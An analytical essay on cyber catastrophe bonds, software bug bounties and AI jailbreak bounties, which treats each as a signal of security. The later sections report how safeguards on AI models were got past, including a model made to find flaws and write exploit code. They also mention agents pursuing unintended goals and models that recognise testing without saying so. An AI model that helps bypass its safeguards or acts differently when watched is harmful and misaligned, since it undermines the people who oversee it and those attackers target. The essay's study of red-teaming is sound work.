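Beazley, an insurer that works partly through Lloyd's of London, sponsored the first cyber catastrophe bond, a private deal, in January 2023. That December it sold a $140 million bond under Rule 144A, an American rule that lets large institutions trade securities not registered with the regulator. Bonds sold this way reach many more investors than private deals and get more coverage in the trade press. Beazley followed with bonds of $160 million and $210 million in 2024 and $300 million in December 2025, according to Artemis.

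Chubb, AXIS, Swiss Re and Hannover Re have sponsored cyber bonds too. The rating agency AM Best counted $1.235 billion of Rule 144A cyber bonds outstanding at the end of 2025, up from $785 million a year earlier, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. That was a little over 2% of the catastrophe bond market.

Most of these bonds pay out based on the sponsor's own losses. The exception among the larger deals is a Swiss Re bond that, according to Artemis, pays out when industry-wide losses pass $9 billion, and investors lose everything at $11.5 billion.

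Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* describes Beazley's 2025 bond, which has three tranches. Investors in the riskiest tranche start losing money if a single cyber event costs Beazley more than $500 million. Losses start at $600 million for the middle tranche and $1 billion for the safest. The modelling firm RMS put the expected losses at 2.05%, 1.31% and 0.82% a year, and the spreads were 10.5%, 9% and 7%.

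Chubb offered investors two versions of a $150 million bond and planned to issue only one. The first covered single large events, as Beazley's bonds do. The second would start paying once a year's losses passed $600 million in total, counting only events that cost at least $25 million. Chubb chose the second version after hearing from investors, and Artemis' *East Lane Re VII Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* gives the bond's spread as 8.5% and its expected loss as 1.57%. CyberCube modelled this bond, so the 1.57% may not be quite comparable with a figure from RMS.

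### A spread ten times the expected loss

Beazley's 2024 bonds paid spreads averaging 10.71 times their expected loss, and its 2025 bond paid 6.84 times, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*. In the last quarter of 2025, the average was 6.49 times for cyber bonds and 2.44 times for all catastrophe bonds. The table compares the cyber bonds with the pandemic bonds. Its last column shows the expected loss an outsider would estimate from the spread alone, assuming the spread is 2 to 5 times the expected loss.

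| Bond | Spread | Modelled expected loss | Multiple | Outsider's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Class A, 2017 | 6.9% | 3.57% | 1.9 | 1.4% to 3.5% |
| Pandemic Class B, 2017 | 11.5% | 7.74% | 1.5 | 2.3% to 5.8% |
| Beazley, 2024 (average) | 12.25% | 1.15% | 10.7 | 2.5% to 6.1% |
| Beazley, 2025, riskiest tranche | 10.5% | 2.05% | 5.1 | 2.1% to 5.3% |
| Beazley, 2025, middle tranche | 9.0% | 1.31% | 6.9 | 1.8% to 4.5% |
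| Beazley, 2025, safest tranche | 7.0% | 0.82% | 8.5 | 1.4% to 3.5% |
| Chubb, 2025 | 8.5% | 1.57% | 5.4 | 1.7% to 4.3% |

The outsider's estimate is below the modelled figure for both pandemic bonds and above it for all the cyber bonds, although a few of the differences are small. The pandemic Class B notes and Beazley's 2024 bonds paid almost the same spread, but the modelled expected loss on the pandemic notes was nearly seven times as high.

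Investors may have thought the cyber models badly underestimated the risk. If they had wanted only the market's usual spread of 2.44 times expected loss, the 8.83% average spread on Beazley's 2025 bond would have implied an expected loss of 3.6% a year, about two and a half times what RMS calculated. An outsider who believed this would conclude that large cyber disasters were much more likely than modelled.

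But investors had other reasons to charge more. The Geneva Association, a research body funded by the insurance industry, found that the first cyber bonds had few buyers and were rarely traded. Their contracts also defined the insured event differently and had different exclusions, such as for war. Investors were unsure how much cyber risk would diversify their portfolios, since an attack that shut down much of the economy would probably reduce the value of their shares and corporate bonds too.

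Across Beazley's three tranches, each extra percentage point of modeled expected loss added about 2.8 points to the spread, on top of a flat charge of about 5 points that had little to do with the model. Lane and Mahul estimated a flat charge of 3.2 points for natural disaster bonds. Three tranches are too few to be sure, but investors would apparently have wanted about 5% a year for a cyber bond with almost no modeled risk. The flat charge could be a fee for taking part in a strange new market or insurance against the model being wrong, and it's unclear from the price which it is.

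Prices then fell quickly. Between Beazley's 2024 bonds and its 2025 bond, the average spread dropped by 28% while the average expected loss rose by a fifth. Two executives at Gallagher Securities said that the extra charge for novelty had "disappeared". Gallagher helped to design and sell the Beazley bond, so it has an interest in telling future sponsors that the price is right. Their colleagues at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re said more cautiously that the charge was "steadily eroding". AM Best also doubted that the charge had gone, since cyber multiples were still far above the 2025 average of 2.97 for property bonds.

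AM Best suggested that spreads fell in 2025 because the sponsors had been unusually open with investors about their customers, their models and how they set prices. If so, the high spreads of 2024 partly reflected what investors didn't know, and spreads fell as they learned more. That would be a real price signal, though mostly about the quality of the sponsors' disclosures. The other explanation is that investors had too much money for the few bonds available, as in the rest of the market. Chubb's spread fits that better, because investors accepted a lower multiple than on its 2024 bond even though the new bond covered a whole year's events, which AM Best would have expected to cost more.

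### A year without prices

Nobody had sold a Rule 144A cyber bond in 2026 by 7 September. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, attributed this to the wider insurance market, where ordinary reinsurers had plenty of money and were offering cyber cover cheaply. They had done the same in 2025, when S&P Global Ratings called this the main obstacle for cyber bonds and expected neither AXIS nor Swiss Re to renew theirs. Investors still wanted catastrophe bonds in general, and sales of Rule 144A catastrophe bonds were on course for a record year, according to *144A catastrophe bond issuance set to break annual issuance record in 2026* (Evans, 2026).

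In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help, as Trout and colleagues describe. Cheap, skilled hacking directly changes cyber risk, but outsiders had little way to see how bond investors priced the change. No new public bond went on sale in the following months, so there was no new spread to compare with the old ones, and existing bonds seldom trade.

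S&P Global reported that the launch had put cyber insurers on guard, although so far AI had mostly affected claims through more convincing scam emails and deepfakes. In July the investment manager Man Group argued that existing cyber bonds should be well protected when models like Mythos become widely available, because the bonds pay out only when a single event causes very high losses, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*.

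This argument is sensible for most of the bonds. Suppose criminals with a strong AI model carry out forty separate attacks in a year, each costing the insurer $30 million. The total is $1.2 billion, but no single attack comes near $500 million, so Beazley's investors lose nothing. But Chubb's 2025 bond adds up the year's events, so the same forty attacks would push Chubb's losses past $750 million, by which point its investors have lost their whole principal.

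The protection also depends on what counts as one event. If all forty attacks used the same software flaw, one contract might treat them as a single event and another as forty. The Geneva Association has complained that definitions are inconsistent, which suggests that neither reading is safe to assume.

If Man Group is right, AI could make hacking far more damaging without changing the spreads on most cyber bonds, because those bonds were never meant to cover that kind of damage. This is much more comforting for investors than for the companies under attack, whose losses would fall outside the bonds' clear terms, as the harm from Ebola did.

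On 23 November 2026, Beazley began seeking $200 million or more from its fifth Rule 144A cyber catastrophe bond (Artemis, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*, 2026). A lower spread than last year's could mean that investors aren't worried about Mythos. It could equally mean that reinsurance is still cheap, or that the bond pays out only at losses so high that Mythos adds little to investors' risk.

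## What software bug bounties reveal about security

Cyber bonds pay out only after attacks have cost their sponsors hundreds of millions of dollars. A bug bounty pays for a much earlier step, finding the flaw that an attacker would use. The browser company Netscape ran one of the first in 1995. Google, Microsoft, Apple and the US Department of Defense have run them since, and AI developers now offer similar bounties to people who break their models' safeguards.

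Companies offer bounties mainly to get flaws fixed. In the early 2000s, two computer scientists thought bounties could also solve an older problem, that customers can't tell secure software from insecure software. The number of flaws a company has patched is a poor guide to security, because a company that looks harder for flaws will patch more of them.

### The cost to break

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw in it. Cryptographers already reasoned this way. A code that costs a thief $1,000 to break is good enough to protect $100.

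A company can measure the cost to break its product by offering a fixed reward for every new flaw, fixing each one reported, and keeping the offer open until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would make money by doing so. If nobody does, the company can claim that breaking its product costs at least as much as the reward. Schechter's example was the security firm RSA, which offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its encryption system. He thought the reward might have helped the system become a standard, even though rival systems rested on firmer mathematics.

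A company can also use this method on a rival's product. If it offers $100 for a flaw in that product and somebody sells it one, a criminal could have bought the flaw for $100 too, so the rival's cost to break is at most $100. If the company's own $250 reward is still unclaimed, it has shown that its product is harder to break.

Ozment's *Bug Auctions* (2004) analyzed Schechter's scheme as an auction in which the reward starts low, rises until someone reports a flaw, and then drops back. In one example, the reward starts at $250 and grows by a dollar an hour. (Ozment writes a dollar a day, but his figures only work with hours.) After 32 days without a report, it reaches $1,018, and the company tells the trade press. Someone who has found a flaw could wait for a higher reward, but another person might report it first and take the money. That risk should keep the company from overpaying.

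Ozment reasoned that customers could safely use a product with an unclaimed reward to protect information whose combined value was no more than that reward. He acknowledged that this limit is far too low to be useful for popular software, and thought the figure was more useful for comparing products.

He also thought an independent third party should check the reports, rank their severity and pay the rewards. Without one, a company could avoid paying by falsely claiming it already knew about a flaw. Even with a third party, a company could bring an expensive reward back down by having an accomplice report a flaw it had planted.

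### When looking for a flaw pays

Schechter's inference assumes that people look for flaws whenever they expect to profit. If an attempt costs a bounty hunter $4,000 of time and the reward is $25,000, the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 16% ($4,000 divided by $25,000). At exactly 16%, a hunter would need 6.25 attempts on average to find a flaw, at a total cost of $25,000. The break-even chance is therefore Schechter's cost to break expressed as a probability.

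An outsider who sees that nobody has claimed the reward needs to know how many people have tried before concluding that the chance of success is below 16%. If the chance were really 16% and the attempts were independent, five attempts would all fail 42% of the time, ten 17% of the time, and twenty 3% of the time. A company that publishes only its payouts leaves out the number of attempts, which is what the outsider most needs.

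The 16% also assumes that a hunter who succeeds collects the full $25,000. The table shows how the threshold changes under less generous assumptions.

| The hunter's situation | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| $4,000 of time, $25,000 for any valid flaw | 16% |
| One valid find in five earns nothing, because somebody else reported it first | 20% |
| The hunter must first spend another $4,000 of time learning the product | 32% |
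| The reward is "up to" $25,000 and usually comes to $10,000 | 40% |
| All three complications at once | 100% |

In the last row, a hunter would break even only if they were certain to succeed. The reward could go unclaimed for years even if any competent person had a 50% chance of breaking the product.

These complications are realistic. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied all the valid security reports they could collect for Firefox and for Chromium, which supplies most of the code for Google's Chrome. About 21% of the Firefox reports and 15% of the Chromium reports repeated an earlier one. Ozment considered the time it takes to learn a product a serious obstacle for newcomers. Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $20,000 for a flaw in Firefox, and a Mozilla committee makes the final decision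 on how severe the flaw is.

In the second half of 2024, Google's main bounty program had a top reward of $101,010 but paid an average of $4,175 per flaw, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). Most of those flaws were less serious than the kind that earns the top reward, so the gap doesn't mean that Google underpays.

### Other reasons why nobody claims a reward

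Many bounties are open only to people the company invites. Sridhar and Ng (2021) report in *Hacking for good* that 79% of programs on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms, are invitation-only. Skilled hunters are also scarce, with the top 7% submitting nearly 40% of the valid reports. An unclaimed reward in a private program therefore partly reflects who was invited, and uninvited attackers could still find a flaw.

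Hunters can't be sure how a company will judge their work either. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) examined 9,942 published reports from 316 programs and found that nearly identical reports sometimes received different verdicts. Hunters with stronger reputations also did slightly better. The evidence is preliminary, but hunters who expect unfair verdicts have less reason to look for bugs.

The company also chooses which products and flaws are eligible. Mozilla usually pays only for Firefox flaws that it rates high or critical. The narrower the scope, the less an outsider can conclude from an unclaimed reward, since an attacker can use a flaw that the company would not pay for.

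Wang and colleagues report that exploit brokers, who buy flaws to resell them, tend to offer rewards orders of magnitude larger than bounties, though only for a select set of flaws. Schechter's assumption that the company would outbid criminals therefore doesn't hold for those flaws. If a hunter sells one to a broker, the company's reward stays unclaimed and the product looks secure.

Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies outside the sectors they analyzed separately, while the median program received four. Financial companies may have better security, or hunters may be selling the flaws to criminals instead of reporting them, since stolen bank accounts are easy to turn into money. Sridhar and Ng discuss both explanations but couldn't tell from their data which was right.

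Paying the reward doesn't keep a flaw off the black market either. Ozment pointed out that a hunter could report a flaw, collect the reward, and then sell the flaw to criminals who would use it before the company released a fix. In Atefi and colleagues' data, fixes for flaws in the version that ordinary users run took an average of 81 days for Chromium and 74 for Firefox. Ozment suggested withholding part of the reward if attackers used the flaw before the fix came out.

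### What researchers have measured

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined the flaws found and money spent in the Chrome and Firefox bounty programs over about three years. Google spent about $580,000 on Chrome's program and paid 501 rewards, while Mozilla spent about $570,000 on Firefox's and paid 190. Outsiders reported 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Both programs seemed good value compared with hiring full-time security researchers.

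These figures work out at about $1,160 per reward for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox. The higher price per flaw is not good evidence that Firefox was harder to break, because Finifter and colleagues found many more critical flaws in Firefox, which they attributed to the way the two browsers were built. The average prices differed at least partly because Mozilla paid a fixed amount per flaw, while Google usually paid little but occasionally paid a lot.

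Walshe and Simpson (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, compared the cost of bounty programs with the cost of staff, using public data from the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The average program paid out $83,950 a year and received 156 valid reports, of which about 13 were critical. They estimated that a new software engineer in London cost about $65,000 in the first year, so the average program cost more than hiring one engineer but less than hiring two.

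The comparison somewhat favors bounties. Sridhar and Ng point out that it omits platform subscriptions and the time staff spend sorting through reports. Walshe and Simpson acknowledge that it also lacks an estimate of how many flaws the engineers would have found or prevented.

Reports to an aging bug bounty program can dry up because hunters have left, even if the product still has flaws. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 public programs on HackerOne. Discoveries surged in the first weeks and then fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so a program receives about 40% as many reports per week once it is ten times as old. Later flaws earned higher rewards on average, but the chance of finding one fell faster than the reward rose, so hunters moved to newly launched programs.

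Maillart and colleagues also found that each hunter can expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one program. They theorize that this is because people bring different skills and habits to the search. If so, a long period without new reports may mean that the current hunters have found what they can, and new ones might soon find more.

Other researchers dispute parts of Maillart and colleagues' findings. Walshe and Simpson found that reports arrived at a fairly constant rate after the initial rush. Sridhar and Ng, who used more than 50,000 valid reports from 2014 to 2020, agreed that older programs receive fewer reports but found no clear sign that new programs draw hunters away. Their data include private programs, which makes them much richer than Maillart and colleagues'. But Ng worked for HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in showing that existing customers don't lose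 out when new ones join.

### Do hunters respond to money?

Schechter's argument depends on higher rewards attracting more searching. Sridhar and Ng estimated that a 10% higher reward brings in only 1% to 2% more valid reports. If that estimate is right, a $50,000 reward would attract little more effort than a $25,000 one, and the size of an unclaimed reward would be weak evidence of security. But Sridhar and Ng could not account for the flaws' severity, and they think they probably underestimated the response.

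Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, had a better test. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, after barely changing its rewards since 2013. The researchers compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The average payment per flaw rose by 177%, but the total number of flaws rose by only 37%, from 35 to 48 a month. Sridhar and Ng found a similarly weak response.

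The response was much stronger for the most serious flaws. Before the change, hunters found roughly one flaw every three months in the most sensitive systems. Afterwards, they found more than three a month. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7. Some of the increase came from hunters who were already looking for flaws in Google's products and turned to more valuable targets. The rest came from a small group of very productive newcomers.

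Wang and colleagues suggest that most bug hunters come across a flaw while using a product and will report it for any reasonable reward, while a few look for flaws as a major source of income and go where the pay is best. The second group matters most for judging security, and its response to pay supports Schechter's theory.

Before July 2024, outsiders could easily have misread the scarcity of reports about Google's most sensitive systems as a sign that these were extremely hard to break. After Google tripled the top reward, it received about ten times as many reports. Many of the flaws therefore probably cost only a little more to find than the old reward would cover. The evidence covers a short period and few flaws, and Wang and colleagues don't rule out other causes for the increase.

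### Do bounties prevent attacks?

None of these studies shows that bounties lead to fewer breaches. Maillart and colleagues and Sridhar and Ng mainly counted reports. Finifter and colleagues, Walshe and Simpson, and Wang and colleagues also looked at severity and cost. To find an effect on breaches, researchers would have to compare attacks on similar companies with and without bounties, or on the same company before and after it started one.

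Atefi and colleagues compared the flaws that hunters reported with those that attackers used. Among more than 31,000 valid reports, they identified 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. These were more serious than the flaws outside hunters usually found. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of outside reports. Hunters also reported relatively few flaws in the part of Firefox where attackers had exploited the most. The comparison is rough because there were so few exploited flaws, but it suggests that a lack of new reports would be better evidence about the flaws hunters look for than about the ones attackers use.

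Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, doubted that finding flaws makes software safer. If a product has a huge number of flaws and people come across them at random, fixing one hardly changes an attacker's chance of finding another. His data could not rule out that people find flaws in a program at a constant rate for years, as they would if the supply were practically endless.

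Atefi and colleagues, by contrast, report that about 9% of the flaws in the versions of Chromium and Firefox that ordinary users run were found independently by at least two people, and that the repeat finds tended to come soon after the first report. If bug hunters often find the same flaws, attackers probably find some of them too, so fixing them helps.

The rate of repeat finds might be a better measure of security than an unclaimed reward. If hunters keep reporting the same few flaws, they have probably found most of what they can find, but if almost every report is new, many more flaws probably remain. A company would also have to publish its repair times, since a flaw fixed within a day leaves little time for anyone else to find it.

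### What AI changes

Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024, partly because AI tools became common among bug hunters in 2025. The other studies use even older data, so they describe a market in which people did most of the searching. Since then, AI has made it easier to write bad reports and to find real flaws.

People send bad reports because even a small chance of a reward can justify the cost. If a plausible report costs $1 to generate and send, a $25,000 reward makes it worth sending whenever the chance of payment is better than one in 25,000. Even before reports were this cheap to produce, public programs received roughly ten times as many invalid reports as private ones. Wang and colleagues write that in 2025 the flood of AI-written "slop" sometimes increased the load on reviewers to a critical degree.

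Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program used on a vast number of devices, complained about it that July in a post called *Death by a thousand slops*. Curl stopped paying rewards in early 2026.

Once a project withdraws its reward, outsiders no longer have even a weak lower bound on the cost of breaking its software. If the reward is still offered, a good report may sit unread among hundreds of bad ones, so an unclaimed reward may only mean that the reviewers are behind. Good bug hunters may also give up on a program that takes months to reply.

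Schechter had already suggested charging people a small fee to submit a report. Such a fee would deter cheap reports much more than expensive ones. A $50 fee would raise the chance of a reward needed to break even from one in 25,000 to about one in 490 for a report that costs $1 to produce, but only from 16% to 16.2% for the serious hunter in the earlier example. The fee would also put off some honest people who find a flaw by accident, and if the company kept the money, it would have a reason to reject reports.

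An unclaimed reward is much better evidence of security when many people have cheap, effective search tools. Suppose the reward is $25,000 and AI reduces the cost of an attempt from $4,000 to $40. An attempt is then worth making if its chance of success is above 0.16%, or one in 625. People would therefore keep looking for flaws at odds that no one would have accepted before.

But attackers can use the same tools. If a flaw used to take 6.25 attempts to find at $4,000 each, finding it now costs $250 instead of $25,000. A reward that nobody claimed in 2024 is therefore poor evidence of what it costs to break the same product in 2026. Google and Mozilla had been paying people to report browser flaws for more than a decade when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the model still found unknown flaws in every major browser.

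Access to models matters too. If an attacker has a better model than the hunters do, the attacker's cost may be far below the reward the hunters failed to claim. If everyone has the same model, many hunters will find the same flaw at about the same time, and only the first will get paid. If ten hunters find each flaw, each can expect a tenth of the reward, so the break-even chance rises from 0.16% to 1.6%.

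Companies can also run the model on their own software before offering a reward, which would leave hunters looking for whatever it missed. To interpret an unclaimed reward, an outsider would need to know which model the company used and whether a better one has come out since.

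## Bounties paid by AI developers

AI developers also pay outsiders to attack the models themselves. They mostly pay for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce something its safeguards should have blocked. The most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a whole class of forbidden requests and so lets someone use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers try bounties for bias and safety problems, because outsiders had too little incentive to look for them. Jailbreak bounties have done better than bias bounties, which barely caught on. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), Twitter is the only company to have run a bias bounty on its own AI tool, in 2021. Companies may fear that a bias bounty looks like an admission of bias, or that it will reveal a fault they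 can fix only by rebuilding the model.

### The contests so far

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two contests to get past classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one jailbreak that would make a guarded Claude model answer ten forbidden questions about weapons, and none succeeded. The prototype they attacked refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so their failure was weak evidence about the security of any product Anthropic would sell.

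In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons, and let the public attack it. An automated grader built on Claude decided whether each answer was detailed enough. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak.

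If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it could truthfully have reported that hundreds of people had tried and failed. It announced the prizes only on the third day, so the money may have attracted the eventual winners, but they may also just have needed more time.

OpenAI has focused its bounties on biology. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that managed it with several jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but cut the number of questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent and doubled the reward.

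Outsiders can't tell why OpenAI doubled the $25,000 bounty. Perhaps nobody had claimed it and OpenAI wanted to attract better people, or somebody had and OpenAI wanted more reports like that one. Or perhaps a jailbreak matters more now that the models are more capable in biology. Entrants can't settle the question because they sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The largest contest of 2026 concerned hacking. In June Anthropic released a new model as Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners, and as Claude Fable 5, for everyone, with classifiers meant to block dangerous uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a public and a private bounty on those safeguards, both run with the security company Gray Swan. The table lists them with the earlier contests.

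| Bounty | Who could enter | Top reward | What counted as success | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype classifiers, 2024 | Invited people | $15,000 | One jailbreak for ten questions | None found in over 3,000 hours |
| Anthropic, public challenge, February 2025 | Anyone | $20,000 | One jailbreak for eight questions | One found in about 3,700 hours; $55,000 paid to four winners |
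| Anthropic, unreleased classifiers, May 2025 | Invited people | $25,000 | A verified universal jailbreak | None given in the closing notice |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | Invited or vetted people | $25,000 | One jailbreak for ten questions | Findings under a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, from April 2026 | Invited or vetted people | $25,000, then $50,000 | One jailbreak for five questions | Findings under a non-disclosure agreement |
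| Anthropic and Gray Swan, public, 2026 | Public | Not stated in the system card | Getting the model to complete hacking tasks | Two narrow successes in about 1,000 hours |
| Anthropic and Gray Swan, private, 2026 | Verified people | Not stated in the system card | The same, on Fable 5 itself | No success in 2,000 submissions |

Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. The total rose to $55,000 because it chose to also reward the other two people who had answered every question.

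### What the 1,000 hours were spent on

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reported that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, repeated the figure.

The system card shows that participants in the public contest spent those hours attacking an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with similar but not identical safeguards. They made about 100,000 attempts, averaging 36 seconds each. Only the private contest tested Fable 5 itself. At the same pace, its 2,000 submissions would represent about 20 hours of work, though the private entrants may well have spent longer on each.

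Anthropic lists other weaknesses. Participants could not automate their attacks on a large scale, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block, as a determined attacker might. The private bounty was also so hard that Anthropic began paying people by the hour to keep them interested. Paying by the hour was probably a good way to find flaws, but the company was then hiring testers, so an unclaimed prize was no longer much evidence of what people would do to win it.

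Specialists got further than the crowd. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) at the UK's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards on single questions within a few hours. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, took five days to adapt an earlier method to the launch version, and then got the guarded Opus model to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

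This suggests that an outsider should care more about who spent the hours than about how many there were, though it doesn't contradict the claim about universal jailbreaks.

### What a jailbreak bounty can measure

The jailbreak bounties provide evidence about how hard one safeguard is to defeat. They provide only indirect evidence about how often a model fails in ordinary use or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, which an outsider might also want to know.

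Measuring how often a model makes ordinary mistakes, such as giving bad medical advice, requires checking a representative sample of its answers. Bounties don't provide one, because bounty hunters look for the worst answers. The Fable 5 system card reports that the new model had become somewhat worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic learned this from its own evaluations, and a hacking bounty could not have shown it.

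The likelihood of a catastrophe through misuse depends on how many people try, whether they get past the safeguards, whether the model's help is enough, and whether anybody stops them in time. A bounty provides evidence about the second of these. Suppose the results showed that a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours of skilled work. How reassuring that is would depend on who is trying. It would put off most lone amateurs, but an intelligence agency could assign ten people and finish in a month.

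A model could also cause harm without an attacker, by pursuing goals nobody gave it. Neither company's jailbreak bounty covers this. Anthropic's public bounty on HackerOne covers the company's infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks, harmful output or hallucinations, though Anthropic accepts reports of these by email.

The closest a developer has come to such a bounty is the public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March. It excludes jailbreaks but pays for reports that one of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf) has done something harmful, provided the harm is plausible and material. A report that an agent wiped a customer's files on its own initiative might qualify. However, most of the listed cases involve an outsider abusing or hijacking the product, and OpenAI requires hijacking failures to recur at least half the time. A similar rule for agents'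 own misbehavior would exclude the rare failures that people worry about most.

Palisade Research, an outside group, has run a bounty for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palisade received 295 submissions between August and September 2025, gave awards to nine and published the submissions. In the winning entries, Palisade marked in red any wording that had nudged the model toward the behavior, so readers can discount those cases.

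This shows that such behavior exists and that outsiders can find it for a prize. It doesn't show how often the behavior occurs, because nobody counted the runs in which agents behaved well. A developer that tried the same thing would also have to deal with models that can often tell when someone is testing them. Anthropic found significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5, and the model did not always mention it. Models might be less likely to recognize bounty hunters working on real tasks as testers than a company's own evaluators, which is a decent reason to try.

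### Who decides what counts

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

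Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the restriction on cyberattacks failed almost at once.

The disagreement is mainly about what should count as a failure. Anthropic had claimed only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which remained true. But anyone who took this as a promise that Fable 5 wouldn't help with hacking had reason to feel misled.

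Another dispute that month raised the same issue. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reported that Anthropic had examined a researcher's examples of a supposed jailbreak and rejected them. The company concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only information already public. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging a complaint about its own product.

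Anthropic has since proposed a 0-to-4 severity scale for hacking jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A judge may raise the level but not lower it, which is a sensible limit on a company grading itself.

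A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores zero overall. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that uncovered it then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would be an odd basis for rewards, because the price of an identical jailbreak would fall as rival models improved. An outsider might mistake the lower price for a change in the safeguard's strength.

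The scale has already changed what Anthropic claims. For a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. "Critical" is the top level of the scale, so the statement does not rule out jailbreaks one level down.

### How much an unclaimed reward is worth

The rewards are small for the work involved. The $55,000 that Anthropic paid in 2025 comes to about $15 per hour of participants' time, and 335 of the 339 participants got nothing. Many presumably took part for the challenge or the reputation. The break-even reasoning that works for software flaws is therefore of little use for understanding these contests.

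Criminals can earn more from a jailbreak than from a bounty. Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to try to break Fable 5's safeguards. If a universal jailbreak could earn a gang $5 million, a $50,000 reward is 1% of that, and honest hunters' failure to claim the reward doesn't show what the gang could achieve with a large budget. The comparison hardly makes sense for biological weapons, since somebody who wants to cause mass death is unlikely to settle for a prize.

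Still, these contests are better evidence than a company's assurance that it has tested its model thoroughly. In the 2025 public challenge, 339 participants knew how far they had got, so if Anthropic had announced that nobody passed, the winners could have contradicted it. A non-disclosure agreement removes most of this protection. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same number of participants and the same total paid, but HackerOne works for Anthropic and isn't disinterested.

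### Making the signal stronger

A developer could give the reward money to a third party before the contest opens, though the terms Anthropic and OpenAI have published don't provide for this. Doing this alone would matter little, because OpenAI can clearly pay $50,000. The third party should also do the judging, as Ozment proposed for software bounties.

Independent judging is mostly untried. The automated grader in Anthropic's 2025 challenge applied one standard to everyone, and the company reported that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of results. But Anthropic built the grader and decided which of the four successful entries were universal. Palisade also judged its own contest, but it didn't sell any of the models, so its judging was closer to independent. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more truthfully once the factories stopped choosing and paying them, which suggests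 that independence could matter a great deal.

Ozment's rising reward would fit these contests well. A reward that started at $25,000 and doubled every month would reach $1.6 million after six months, and it would be impressive if no one had found a universal jailbreak by then. OpenAI instead raised its reward to $50,000 in a single step, at a time it chose, when it added a new model to the contest. Frequent updates to safeguards are an obstacle, because an unclaimed reward for breaking last month's version is weak evidence about this month's. Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks of Fable 5's launch. For the 2025 challenge, it kept the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone was attacking the same system.

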